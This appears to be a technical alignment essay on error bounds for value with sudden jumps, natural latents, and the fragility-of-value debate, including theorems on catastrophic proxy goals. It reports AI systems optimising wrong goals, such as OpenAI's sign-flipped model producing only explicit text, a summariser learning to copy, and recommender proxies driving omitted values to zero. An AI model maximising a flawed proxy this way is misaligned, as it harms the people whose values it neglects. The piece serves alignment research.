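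Leaving out a feature is much worse than misjudging its weight, because it sets the weight to zero, which isn't within any factor of the true value. The metric therefore needs a complete list of the kinds of difference that matter, with a rough weight for each. That is far less than a full account of human values, but it is still information about them.

The list doesn't have to mention every physical cause. If it includes a child's health and survival, a bisimulation metric calculated from the facts of biology can put the egg with the progeria letter far from the egg without it. Most of the information the metric needs is then about how the world works, and that information has to be correct. Before geneticists traced progeria to LMNA, a metric calculated from the best available model would have put the two eggs at distance 0, however well the list captured what people care about.

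## Error bounds that allow for sudden drops in value

A metric that places an egg with the single-letter DNA mutation that causes progeria far from an egg without it makes utility smooth, but any model that might confuse the two then has a large worst-case error. An alternative is to keep an ordinary physical metric, accept that utility sometimes jumps, and count how often a model's errors put a state on the wrong side of a jump.

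Such jumps are common in everyday life. *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods*, an article about legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell's work, describes preferences with a cutoff, where utility jumps once someone has enough of a good. For example, a bridge that spans nine tenths of a river is worth about as much as no bridge.

### A separate term for jumps

Divide the states into regions, such as intact and melted reactor cores, so that utility has Lipschitz constant L within each region. Let J be the most that crossing into another region can add to a difference in utility. For a predicted outcome x and a true outcome y,

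|U(x) − U(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) + J · c(x, y),

where c is 1 if x and y are in different regions and 0 otherwise. Now average both sides over everything that is uncertain. The average of d is the model's error ε, and the average of c is δ, the chance that the predicted and true outcomes fall on opposite sides of a jump. Therefore

|E[U(x)] − E[U(y)]| ≤ Lε + Jδ.

If δ is 0, the bound reduces to Lε. A planner who uses the model to choose an action loses at most 2(Lε + Jδ), provided that ε and δ are large enough to cover every available action.

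In the reactor that melts above 601 °C, L is 0.001 per degree and J is 0.699. The 2-degree mistake about setting A crosses the threshold, so the bound on the misjudgement is 0.002 + 0.699 = 0.701. Setting B stays below the threshold, so the bound there is 0.002. The operator who chose A therefore loses at most the sum of these, 0.703, and the actual loss was about 0.702. The ordinary Lipschitz bound for the same decision was 280.

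The improvement is even larger for genomes. In the earlier illustration, where one substitution in 10,000 is harmful, L is 0 and J is 0.5. The chance that 75 random substitutions include a harmful one is at most 0.75 percent, so the bound is 0.00375, compared with the Lipschitz bound of 75.

The expression L·d + J·c is a distance, and utility has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 under it. It resembles the metric that counted a meltdown as a difference of 700 degrees, and writing it down requires the same information about values, but now a meltdown counts only in proportion to its probability. If the model puts the core on the wrong side of the threshold once in a thousand runs, the jump term is 0.0007.

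Machine learning researchers use a very similar bound. Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, study predictors that learn from labelled data in one setting, such as photographs from one camera, and are then applied to unlabelled data in another. They pair examples from the two settings and let φ(λ) limit the share of pairs whose labels differ by more than λ times the distance between the examples. Their bound on the error in the new setting includes the term kMφ(λ), which plays the same role as Jδ. Here M is the largest possible difference between labels, and k is how steeply the penalty grows with the size of a mistake. *Multi-source Domain Adaptation via Weighted Joint Distributions Optimal Transport* (2020) explains the proof step: the Lipschitz limit holds with probability 1 − φ(λ), and M bounds the label difference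 in the remaining cases.

Raising λ leaves fewer exceptional pairs, so what counts as a jump is partly a choice. If the reactor's value drops within a hundredth of a degree, we can treat the drop as a steep slope, with L at 70 per degree, or as a jump, with L at 0.001. Treating it as a jump gives a much better bound unless the model is accurate to a small fraction of a degree.

### How often outcomes fall near a jump

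Estimating δ directly requires knowing where the model's mistakes fall relative to the jumps. If outcomes rarely fall near a jump, the size of the mistakes is enough to bound δ. *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation* (2019) uses the extreme case, with no data near the boundary between two classes, as an example where a Lipschitz condition holds.

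Let p(r) be the chance that the true outcome lies within distance r of a jump, meaning within r of some state in another region. If the prediction and the truth are in different regions, then either the truth is within r of a jump or the prediction is more than r away from the truth. The second case has a probability of at most ε/r, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average error above ε. So

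δ ≤ p(r) + ε/r.

Suppose L and J are both 1, the average error ε is 0.001, and the true outcome has a 1 percent chance of lying within 0.05 of a jump. Then δ is at most 0.01 + 0.001/0.05 = 0.03, and the misjudgement is at most 0.001 + 0.03 = 0.031, nearly all of which comes from the jumps.

We can choose r freely, but a smaller r decreases p(r) and increases ε/r. In this example, if p(r) = 0.2r, the best choice is an r of about 0.07, which limits δ to 0.028. In general, if p(r) = Cr, the best limit on δ is 2√(Cε). Reducing the model's error by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the jump term by only a factor of 10.

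A guarantee about the largest error is much more useful than one about the average. If the error never exceeds 0.001, the predicted and true outcomes can be on opposite sides of a jump only when the true outcome is within 0.001 of it. With p(r) = 0.2r, the probability of this is 0.0002, and the whole bound falls from 0.031 to 0.0012. An average error of 0.001 still allows the model to be off by 0.05 in 2 percent of cases, and all of those mistakes could cross a jump.

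For genomes, p(r) doesn't help, because one letter separates a healthy egg from one with progeria, so p(r) is 1 once r reaches one letter. The earlier figure of 0.00375 relied on the substitutions being random, which is information about δ, not about how far healthy genomes are from a jump.

### The portmanteau theorem

Often nobody knows p(r), but it may be reasonable to assume that the true outcome has no chance of landing exactly on a jump. The assumption is useful because of the portmanteau theorem, a standard result in probability theory. By this theorem, a sequence of probability distributions converges weakly to a limit if and only if expected values converge for every bounded function whose discontinuities have probability zero under the limit.

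Here the sequence is the predictions of better and better models, and the limit is the true distribution of outcomes. If the Wasserstein distance between prediction and truth shrinks to zero, and utility's jumps have probability zero under the true distribution, then the error in expected utility also shrinks to zero. When utility is Lipschitz between jumps, this also follows from the bound above. Setting r to √ε gives the bound Lε + J(p(√ε) + √ε), and as ε shrinks, p(√ε) approaches the probability of landing exactly on a jump, which is zero.

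A more accurate prediction may not reduce the error in value if the true state is exactly at a sudden drop. Suppose that greenhouse plants worth 0.4 survive at exactly 0 °C but die at anything colder, and that tonight's low will be exactly 0 °C. A model that predicts a low of −0.1 °C gets the value wrong by 0.4, and so does one that predicts −0.0001 °C. The error stays at 0.4 for any prediction below 0 °C, however close.

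The theorem also doesn't limit how slowly the error shrinks. Suppose the true low is always above freezing, but the chance that it is within 0.01 °C of freezing is one half, within 0.001 °C one third, within 0.0001 °C one quarter, and so on. If a model's predictions are always too low by a ten-billionth of a degree, it still wrongly predicts freezing 10 percent of the time. Reducing that to 1 percent requires an error of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ degrees. This distribution is contrived, but someone who doesn't know p(r) can't rule it out.

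If the condition holds for every action on a finite list, a planner's errors in judging them all eventually become small. With infinitely many thermostat settings, there may always be some setting close enough to the jump that the current model is badly wrong about it. The theorem applies to genomes but is of little use there, because utility on a finite set has no discontinuities and predictions approach the truth only when they put nearly the right probability on each exact genome.

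### The pointers problem

All of this treats value as a function of physical states, but people care about things like trees, friends and health. Perhaps changing a few atoms rarely matters because it rarely affects such things.

*The Pointers Problem* starts from Wentworth's point that utility takes variables in people's own models as inputs. Most of these variables are latent, meaning that people infer them instead of observing them. For instance, people can't directly observe another person's happiness, but they want others to be happy, not just to seem happy. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds lower if mass graves appear in the news, but misses a genocide that the pictures don't show. The AI could conclude that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones.

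The pointers problem is to determine what in the world, if anything, these latent variables correspond to. Some, such as perpetual motion machines, probably correspond to nothing. Others clearly correspond to something. Wentworth's example is "tree", which refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so even an alien could notice that studying one tree provides information about others.

The problem matters for smoothness because we can't ask how steeply value changes with the physical state until we know which states count as containing, say, a happy person. *Values*, an introductory page about the theory of agents, adds that people's models change as they learn, and that there may be no sensible way to carry the old values over to the new model. If someone revises what they count as a person, their utility for a state can jump even though the state is physically the same.

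### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, describe latent variables that two minds with different concepts can be sure of translating. Suppose the minds make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each uses latent variables that fully explain how the parts are related. One mind's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the other's, whatever the other's is, exactly when it meets two conditions:

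- **Mediation:** once someone knows the variable, learning about one part reveals nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** one can work out the variable from either part alone.

A gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any moderately large chunk is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely. Given the temperature, the detailed arrangement of molecules in one chunk gives almost no information about their arrangement in a distant chunk.

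The guarantee holds because a variable that explains the whole relationship between the two parts must contain everything they have in common. That includes the natural latent, which can be recovered from each part alone. Conversely, a variable that is always translatable must be recoverable from each part alone, because the other mind could use a complete description of one part as its latent variable. For natural latents, the guarantee would solve much of the pointers problem.

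An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, uses a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that one can recover the variable while ignoring any one part. If somebody rolls a biased die 1,000 times, any 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000. A single roll gives a much worse estimate, so the bias fails the stronger condition if each roll is a part. It approximately satisfies that condition if the parts are the first 500 rolls and the last 500.

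Suppose that value depends only on such a variable, and that we change only one part of the system. The variable as recovered from the other parts can't change, because the recovery never used the altered part. If the recovery is correct both before and after the change, the value must be the same too. In the die example, this holds for replacing any one roll. If the bias can be recovered from either half of the rolls, it also holds for replacing all 500 rolls in one half.

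The variable must not depend on fine details. According to the post, the exact average of all 1,000 rolls is not a natural latent because, together with 999 of the rolls, it reveals the last one. Changing one roll does not affect a value function that depends on roughly how often the die shows six, but it can affect one that depends on whether the number of sixes is odd.

### Typical states and chosen ones

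In practice the recovery is only approximately right. Suppose it fails for a share q of the states that normally occur. If we replace one part of a random state with a random alternative that fits the rest equally well, the new state is as typical as the old one, so the recovery fails for each state with probability at most q. The value is therefore unchanged with probability at least 1 − 2q. The result doesn't cover replacements that someone chooses, because the new state may be one that doesn't normally occur.

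Wentworth and Lorell measure the failure of redundancy in bits of entropy, which is also an average. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first result. This average combines almost no uncertainty for most coins with about one bit for the roughly 6 percent of coins whose bias is within 0.03 of a half. p(r) matters again here because the high-level variable has a cutoff and is unreliable only when the coin's bias is near it.

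Value functions that agree on typical states can differ elsewhere. Suppose a bit is stored as three copies that always agree in practice, so only 111 and 000 occur. One value function takes a majority vote and another reads just the first copy. On the states that occur, the two functions are equal and any one copy is enough to recover the value, so redundancy in those states can't be used to distinguish them. But if somebody deliberately flips the first copy of 111, the majority vote still gives 1, while the other function gives 0.

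Progeria passes the redundancy test almost perfectly. It affects at most about one newborn in four million, so someone who ignores the DNA letter that causes it and always predicts "no progeria" is nearly always right, with only about six millionths of a bit of uncertainty remaining. Yet editing that letter in a healthy egg gives the child a fatal disease. This doesn't contradict the theorem about translation, but it means that natural latents limit the harm from ordinary variation much better than the harm from an intruder, or from an optimiser that seeks out rare exceptions.

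Natural latents also may not exist. For example, two flips of a biased coin have no good natural latent, because they aren't enough to identify the bias. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* notes that one percent noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent, so the theory has to rely on approximate ones.

Natural latents can depend heavily on rare possibilities. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers a channel that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and another is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The first agent's natural latent is the million-bit message, while the second's is empty. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, because that much evidence would change either agent's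 mind. One commenter replied that a small amount of evidence sometimes should overturn a person's concepts, as when a short paper settles a dispute between two theories. That seems right, but it also means that two models can have a small divergence, relative to the size of the system, without sharing the variables people care about.

### A button that may never be pressed

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues against "reductive utility", the view that a rational agent's utility is a computable function of the complete physical state of the universe.

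Computability implies a kind of continuity. Suppose a program calculates utility to within 0.01 from an endless list of facts about the world. It has to stop at some point, perhaps after reading a thousand facts. Every world that shares those facts gets the same answer, so their utilities differ by at most 0.02.

Demski's counterexample is a button that someone can press on any day they like. A history is good (utility 1 on the scale used here) if the person ever presses the button, and bad (utility 0) if they never do. If we write 0 for each day without a press and 1 for the day of the press, the bad history is an endless row of zeros. A history with a press on day one million matches it for the first 999,999 days, and a later press can make the match as long as we like. Utility therefore jumps at the bad history. Utility is also uncomputable, because a program that looks for a 1 in an endless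 row of zeros never finishes.

Bounds that allow for jumps can handle this case if the bad history is unlikely enough. Suppose the person has a 10 percent chance of pressing the button each day until they press it. The chance that they still haven't pressed it after 44 days is just under 1 percent, so a model that correctly predicts those 44 days misjudges expected utility by less than 0.01. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the person will never press it, no finite number of correctly predicted days can guarantee an error below 0.1.

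Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It assigns utilities directly to events, such as "the button gets pressed this week", and doesn't require complete worlds to exist. The utility of an event must equal the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the more specific events it divides into. An agent then only needs to update its expectations. If it starts with a 10 percent chance of never pressing the button, and otherwise a 10 percent chance of pressing it on each remaining day, its expected utility is 0.9 at first and falls to about 0.08 after 44 days without a press. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function over worlds, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

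A critical reviewer of the post agrees that tying utility to microscopic physics is a real problem, since people's understanding of physics changes, but doubts that we need uncomputable utilities or that this framework makes them easy to handle. Suppose someone picks a random computer program and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can compute what happens on any given day, but no algorithm can compute the probability that the button ever gets pressed. Demski later conceded that he had made reductive utility more extreme than necessary in order to make several points at once.

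If Demski is right, human values may not be functions on physical state space, smooth or otherwise. This matters less in practice than it sounds, because any actual model divides the possible outcomes into finitely many descriptions, and we can still ask for the utility of each description and look for jumps between similar ones. The argument is stronger for endless histories, where no finite description determines whether the button ever gets pressed.

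### What to report besides the error

The same ε can be harmless for one action and dangerous for another. Suppose the reactor model is never wrong by more than 2 degrees. The true temperature is within 2 degrees of the melting threshold in 0.1 percent of runs at one setting and in 10 percent at another. The bound on the misjudgement is about 0.0027 at the first setting and 0.072 at the second.

A modeller should therefore report where the known jumps are, how much value is lost at each, and p(r) for several values of r and for every action being considered. It also matters whether ε is an average or a maximum, because the jump term was much smaller with a maximum. Directly testing how often predictions fall on the wrong side of a jump gives a better estimate of δ than deriving it from p(r), and for genomes only direct testing gives a useful estimate.

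The modeller may not know the true outcomes that p(r) describes, but the same argument works with the true and predicted outcomes swapped. If the predicted outcome is more than r away from every jump, the true outcome can be on the other side of a jump only if the error is larger than r. Given a list of the jumps, the modeller can therefore calculate p(r) from the model's predictions.

Compiling that list is harder, since some jumps may still be undiscovered, as the progeria mutation once was. The reported p(r) leaves out unknown jumps, even those close to the outcomes, so the modeller also needs to report how they searched for jumps and which kinds of change they didn't test.

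## The fragility-of-value argument: optimising a slightly wrong goal

The bounds so far apply to planners with the right goal and a slightly wrong model of the world. An agent might instead predict the world perfectly but pursue a slightly wrong goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* argues that this could destroy nearly everything people care about.

### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky claims that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless "a goal system with detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. (Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to judge and revise their morals.) The essay supports this with three imagined minds, each of which has almost all of human value but lacks one part:

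- **No boredom:** the mind replays a single, highly optimised experience until the end of time.
- **No concern for whether feelings match reality:** the mind feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends, but it has done neither.
- **No value placed on experience:** the mind makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is unsure whether this case is possible.

Yudkowsky adds that "Not every single blow will shatter all value", and claims only that more than one kind of single omission would.

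Yudkowsky argues that most possible maximisers would not get bored as humans do. They would explore only until further exploration stopped being useful, and would then repeat the best option they had found, whereas humans want some novelty for its own sake. Even a very intelligent mind would not notice that its goal was wrong and fix it, because it would judge any change to the goal by the goal it already had.

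### Written goals and learned goals

Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, questioned this argument in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). In Yudkowsky's examples, someone writes down what is good and forgets an entire ingredient. Grace compares this to describing a face in words and forgetting the nostrils. A machine learning system trained on many faces also generates them with slight errors, but they usually look very much like faces. A system that learned what human flourishing looks like might get similarly close to the real thing. Even a written description could be good if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

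Grace also doubts that the slightest gap between what is truly good and a description of it would lose everything. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep modifying them, and the outcome then depends on how fast people correct errors compared with how fast the systems gain influence. Companies and political processes already pursue goals that don't quite match human values, and laws and social pressure keep correcting them.

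One reader replied that a maximiser would find and exploit "bugs" in its learned model of morality. This is a good reply to the comparison with faces, because maximising a learned goal is like searching all possible images for the one a system scores highest as a face, which is different from asking the system for a typical face.

Learned goals also include mistakes in the feedback. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training an early language model to write summaries that people preferred. OpenAI had asked the raters only to check the summaries for accuracy, but the raters preferred sentences copied straight from the original text, so the model learned to copy.

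### What counts as a slightly wrong goal

John Wentworth replied to Grace that nobody has defined the relevant distance. The same concern came up in the dispute with Rohin Shah about learned similarity. Wentworth allowed that value might not be fragile if we measure distance by human concepts, but we don't know how to formalise that distance, and value is fragile under many mathematically simple measures.

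Alex Turner later argued that the participants were debating different propositions without noticing. Turner treats fragility as a kind of sensitivity, meaning how much a set of perturbations changes the value of an outcome. Assessing it requires specifying the perturbations, a starting point, and the dynamics that lead from there to the outcome. A perturbation might alter a perfect maximiser's utility function, or the training of a system that learns values. Replacing the maximiser with something that optimises less hard changes the dynamics, and the same flaw in the goal may then do much less harm.

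Wentworth preferred to represent the dynamics only as limits on which states the agent can reach. One can then ask when the best reachable state under the altered goal is also nearly the best under the original. The mathematical results below mostly take this form. Wentworth's model of steep and flat directions also comes from this exchange.

How distance is measured matters a lot, even for written goals. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a research note from the group Dovetail, points out that putting a minus sign in front of a utility function changes about one bit but makes the worst state the best. The note adds that small changes usually have small effects.

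OpenAI once accidentally trained a language model to pursue the wrong goal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a training process that rewarded a model for text people liked and penalised it for straying too far from natural language. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

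On a scale from 0 to 1, reversing the sign of U gives 1 − U. The two formulas are nearly identical as text, but their values for the best state differ by 1, the largest possible difference. The number of characters changed is therefore a poor measure of how different two goals are.

The amount of training data can be just as misleading. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) examines how fine-tuning on only 1,000 pairs of answers about medicine or finance can invert the preferences of a reward model, which scores other models' answers. Training language models on the same pairs had nowhere near as large an effect.

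### Errors that are small everywhere

A more useful measure is the largest difference between the values that two goals give to the same state. Let U be the true utility function and G the proxy, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. (Here ε is an error about value, not about the state of the world.) Let x* be the best state according to U, and x_G the best according to G. Then

U(x_G) ≥ G(x_G) − ε ≥ G(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε.

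Someone who maximises G therefore loses at most 2ε of true utility.

The derivation has the same steps as the one for a slightly wrong model, where the loss was at most 2Lε. Here the error is already measured in value, so L drops out and the bound holds however rough the functions are. If a proxy rates every possible genome to within 0.01 of its true value, maximising it loses at most 0.02, even though one letter can lower U by 0.5 and L is about three billion. To be that accurate, the proxy must have nearly the same jumps as U. For instance, it must rate the egg with the progeria letter at least 0.48 below the egg without it.

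The fragility argument therefore depends on errors that are small on average but large somewhere, not on human values being rough in physical space. If a proxy rates 999,999 out of a million states exactly right but gives the worst state the highest rating, its average error is at most a millionth of the rating scale, yet a maximiser chooses the worst state.

Even a limit that holds everywhere can be useless if ε is large compared with the differences between the outcomes an agent can achieve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an example with three states. An agent usually waits a long time in a common state, which gives no reward. It then reaches an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1, and can move on to a goal state with a large reward before returning to the common state.

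Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the wait averages 100 steps. An agent that keeps going round earns 99 about every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 instead of −1, because people value it as a step towards the goal. The agent can average a proxy reward of 5 per step by staying there forever, but only about 1 by moving on. So it stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

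The available true averages range only from −1 to 0.97, so a guarantee of losing at most 12 rules out none of them, although the proxy's error of 6 is small next to a reward of 100. Marklund and colleagues prove that even the slightest mixing of means and ends has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

They also show that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices produces this kind of mixing. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, the method can infer that she enjoys vegetables more. Learned goals may leave out less than written ones, as Grace expects, but they can still contain errors that lead a maximiser to the worst outcome.

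### Catastrophic goals that pass a test

In practice, nobody can check a goal on every state. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether weaker tests would be enough. They imagine researchers who train an agent and can guarantee only that its value function G passes some test of similarity to U. If G passes, the researchers deploy the agent to optimise the world.

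An optimiser, in their definition, takes a goal G, an initial probability distribution over states and a number k for its optimising power, and returns a new distribution. It must satisfy four conditions:

- With k = 0, the distribution doesn't change.
- More power never lowers the expected value of G.
- As k grows without limit, the probability that G exceeds any level below its highest value (or least upper bound) approaches 1.
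- The expected value of G approaches that highest value.

For bounded goals, the last two conditions are equivalent. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the initial probability of each state x by e^(k·G(x)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Another optimiser puts all probability on a single best state whenever k is above 0.

Cross and colleagues call G η-catastrophic if the expected value of U ends up no higher than η as k grows, for every optimiser and every initial distribution. If η is the lowest value U takes, they call such a G catastrophic. This definition is demanding, since a goal doesn't count as catastrophic if even one optimiser would do better with it.

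Their first theorem is about worlds with finitely many states. They illustrate it with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains are arriving. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

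If all four settings are equally likely at first, expected human value is 0.5. A Boltzmann optimiser with k = 10 raises the probability of a crash to 70 percent, and expected human value falls to 0.26. With k = 50, a crash is more than 99 percent likely and expected human value is below 0.01.

G passes the test here if it disagrees with U on at most a fraction β of states. If U is not constant and no state has the perfect value of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. The proof uses the same construction as the table, in which G gives the worst state a value of 1 and matches U everywhere else. A junction with 20 switches has about a million settings, and a test that excludes every catastrophic proxy can't allow a disagreement on even one of them, so only U itself would pass.

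More disagreement is tolerable if people consider some states perfect. If N states have a value of 1 and U takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy passes only if β is at least (N + 1) divided by the number of states. The proxy must also downgrade every perfect state, or some optimiser could settle on one. If people rated the first railway setting 1 instead of 0.9, the threshold would rise from a quarter to a half. But an agent that disagreed about only one setting could still rate the crash 1, equal to the best setting. Its goal wouldn't be catastrophic by the definition, but it might still choose the crash.

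The second theorem covers continuous worlds. A state is now a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, which could be the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Both U and G are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. G passes the test if, at a random state, it differs from U by more than α with probability less than β. The researchers can draw the random states from any distribution with a probability density. The theorem is that for every U, however small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes.

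To build one, Cross and colleagues first flatten the top and bottom of U by less than α. They then add a thin spike that rises to 1 at a state where U is 0, and a second spike that drops to 0 at some other state so that the proxy still uses the whole scale. If the spikes are thin enough, a random state falls inside them with probability less than β. The proxy's only best state is one of the worst states according to U, and every optimiser ends up there as its power grows.

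The theorem applies to the smoothest U as well as to very jagged ones. Only the proxy has to be steep, because its thin spike has steep sides.

### Whether smoothness would help

If the proxy must be smooth too, it can't have thin spikes. Suppose U and G both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L on an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, where the distance between two states is the largest difference in any coordinate. Suppose also that they differ by more than α on less than a fraction β of the cube. Then they differ everywhere by less than

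α + 2Lβ^(1/n).

To see why, take any state x. The states within a distance r of x include a smaller cube with sides of length r and volume rⁿ. Let r be just under β^(1/n), so that this cube has more volume than the set of states where U and G differ by more than α. The cube must then contain a state y where they differ by at most α. Moving from y to x changes each function by at most L·r, so the difference between them grows by at most 2Lr.

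Maximising G then loses less than 2α + 4Lβ^(1/n), by the 2ε bound. This guarantee is strong with one coordinate. If L is 1 and β is 0.001, the term 2Lβ^(1/n) in the limit on the difference is only 0.002. But it rises to 0.2 with three coordinates and to about 1 with ten, where the limit rules out nothing. Reducing the term to 0.1 requires a β of about 10⁻¹³ with ten coordinates and about 10⁻¹³⁰ with a hundred. Describing the positions of the air molecules in one room takes more than 10²⁷ coordinates.

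A better proof wouldn't remove the problem. Let a state have ten coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and let U = m, where m is the largest coordinate. Let G be the larger of min(m, 0.99) and 1 − m. Both functions have L = 1, the smallest value possible for a utility function that uses the whole scale on this cube. They differ by more than 0.01 only if all ten coordinates are below 0.495, which is true of fewer than one state in a thousand. Yet G is highest where every coordinate is 0, which is the state where U is lowest. With a single coordinate, the two functions would differ by that much on almost half of all states, and testing random states would quickly reveal it.

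Smoothness therefore helps if value depends on only a few quantities and changes gradually with each. With three coordinates and a β of one in a million, the second term is 0.02. Smoothness doesn't help with detailed physical states, where n is enormous, or with genomes, where L is in the billions.

### Leaving out an attribute

Random tests treat a goal as a list of ratings for states. Yudkowsky's examples describe goals in terms of attributes, such as novelty and experience, and leave one out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, analyses this case. In its model, people want more of every attribute, but resources are limited and the proxy counts only some of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could reduce an omitted attribute further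 and use the freed resources to increase one that counts.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, since these are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. While optimising the proxy, the system could pass through a state where all four are 5 and utility is 20, the maximum. But it would end with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the others at 0, for a utility of 14.1. The early improvement makes the later decline harder to anticipate.

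An attribute's lowest possible value isn't always terrible, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. Loosely, it means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than any chosen level. They prove that if and only if this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

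In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted attributes may not be able to fall far. In one of Neth's examples, utility is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. If both start at 2, maximising the proxy raises happiness to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to zero, so utility rises from 4 to about 4.25. The condition is too strong because no utility function with a lowest value can satisfy it. The theorem therefore never applies to utility scaled from 0 to 1, although optimising a proxy can clearly still do harm in that case.

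Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they are now. For example, if happiness and beauty both start at 3, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. The condition works for bounded utility. Because it requires only a ranking of states, it doesn't determine how much is lost. Yudkowsky's claim requires the loss of everything, but the condition can also be met when only a thousandth is lost.

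### Getting the trade-offs wrong

Neth also points out that a proxy can count every attribute and still be wrong about how much each one matters. Cross and colleagues analyse this case in their third theorem, where the agent's goal increases with exactly the same attributes as U but may trade them off differently. When the set of possible attribute levels is bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when U is η or lower somewhere on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can increase unless another decreases.

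Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can serve fewer meals made from better ingredients or more meals made from worse ones. A goal can increase with both attributes and still be highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction entirely.

The size of the loss depends on whether people need both attributes. Suppose m² + s² can be at most 1, where m is meals and s is satisfaction. If value is m + s, the best state is worth about 1.41 and the state with only meals is worth 1, so the loss is 29 percent. If value is mostly the smaller of the two, say min(m, s) + 0.01(m + s), the best state is worth about 0.72 and the state with only meals is worth 0.01, so the loss is about 99 percent, even though the agent's goal includes every attribute people value.

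The test in this theorem doesn't limit how wrong the trade-offs are, and a limit can help a lot. Suppose U is a weighted sum of attributes that can't be negative, and each weight in the proxy G is within a factor c of the true weight. Then G is always between U/c and cU, so maximising it yields at least 1/c² of the best possible value. If the weights are off by at most a factor of two, maximising G preserves at least a quarter of that value, so the loss can be large but the future isn't worthless.

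A proxy that counts every attribute can be fully catastrophic only if some possible state is better than each other state in at least one attribute and worse in at least one. Cross and colleagues consider sets of possible states with this shape unnatural. They say the same of shapes that rule out even partly catastrophic proxies, so such a proxy can typically be partly catastrophic but not fully.

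### Existence and likelihood

The three theorems in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* prove that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues emphasise this limit and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They call the spiked proxy not particularly natural. Estimating how likely catastrophe is would require a probability distribution over the goals that training could produce. A distribution that favours simpler goals would depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and a suitable choice of language can make the probability of any given goal as high or low as one wants.

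The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an argument, extremal Goodhart, that does bear on likelihood. Two goals may agree on familiar states because both developed to fit them, yet be unrelated across the far larger space that a powerful optimiser searches. The best state under one goal would then be no better under the other than a state picked at random. If only a tiny fraction of possible states are any good, a random one is almost certainly worthless. The outcome would therefore be worthless rather than the worst possible, and the argument does not depend on a deliberately placed spike.

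Carlsmith notes that somebody still has to explain when and why the goals become unrelated. The argument, as usually stated, also applies to differences between people. Some people would be content to repeat one wonderful experience forever, or to live in a convincing simulation, and Yudkowsky counts both futures as worthless. If every small difference were fatal under strong optimisation, nearly everyone's ideal future would be worthless to nearly everyone else. Carlsmith thinks many people's ideal futures would be far better than that by one another's standards. If so, at least some differences between goals are harmless, and anyone making the argument needs to identify the ones that aren't.

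### Weaker optimisation and later correction

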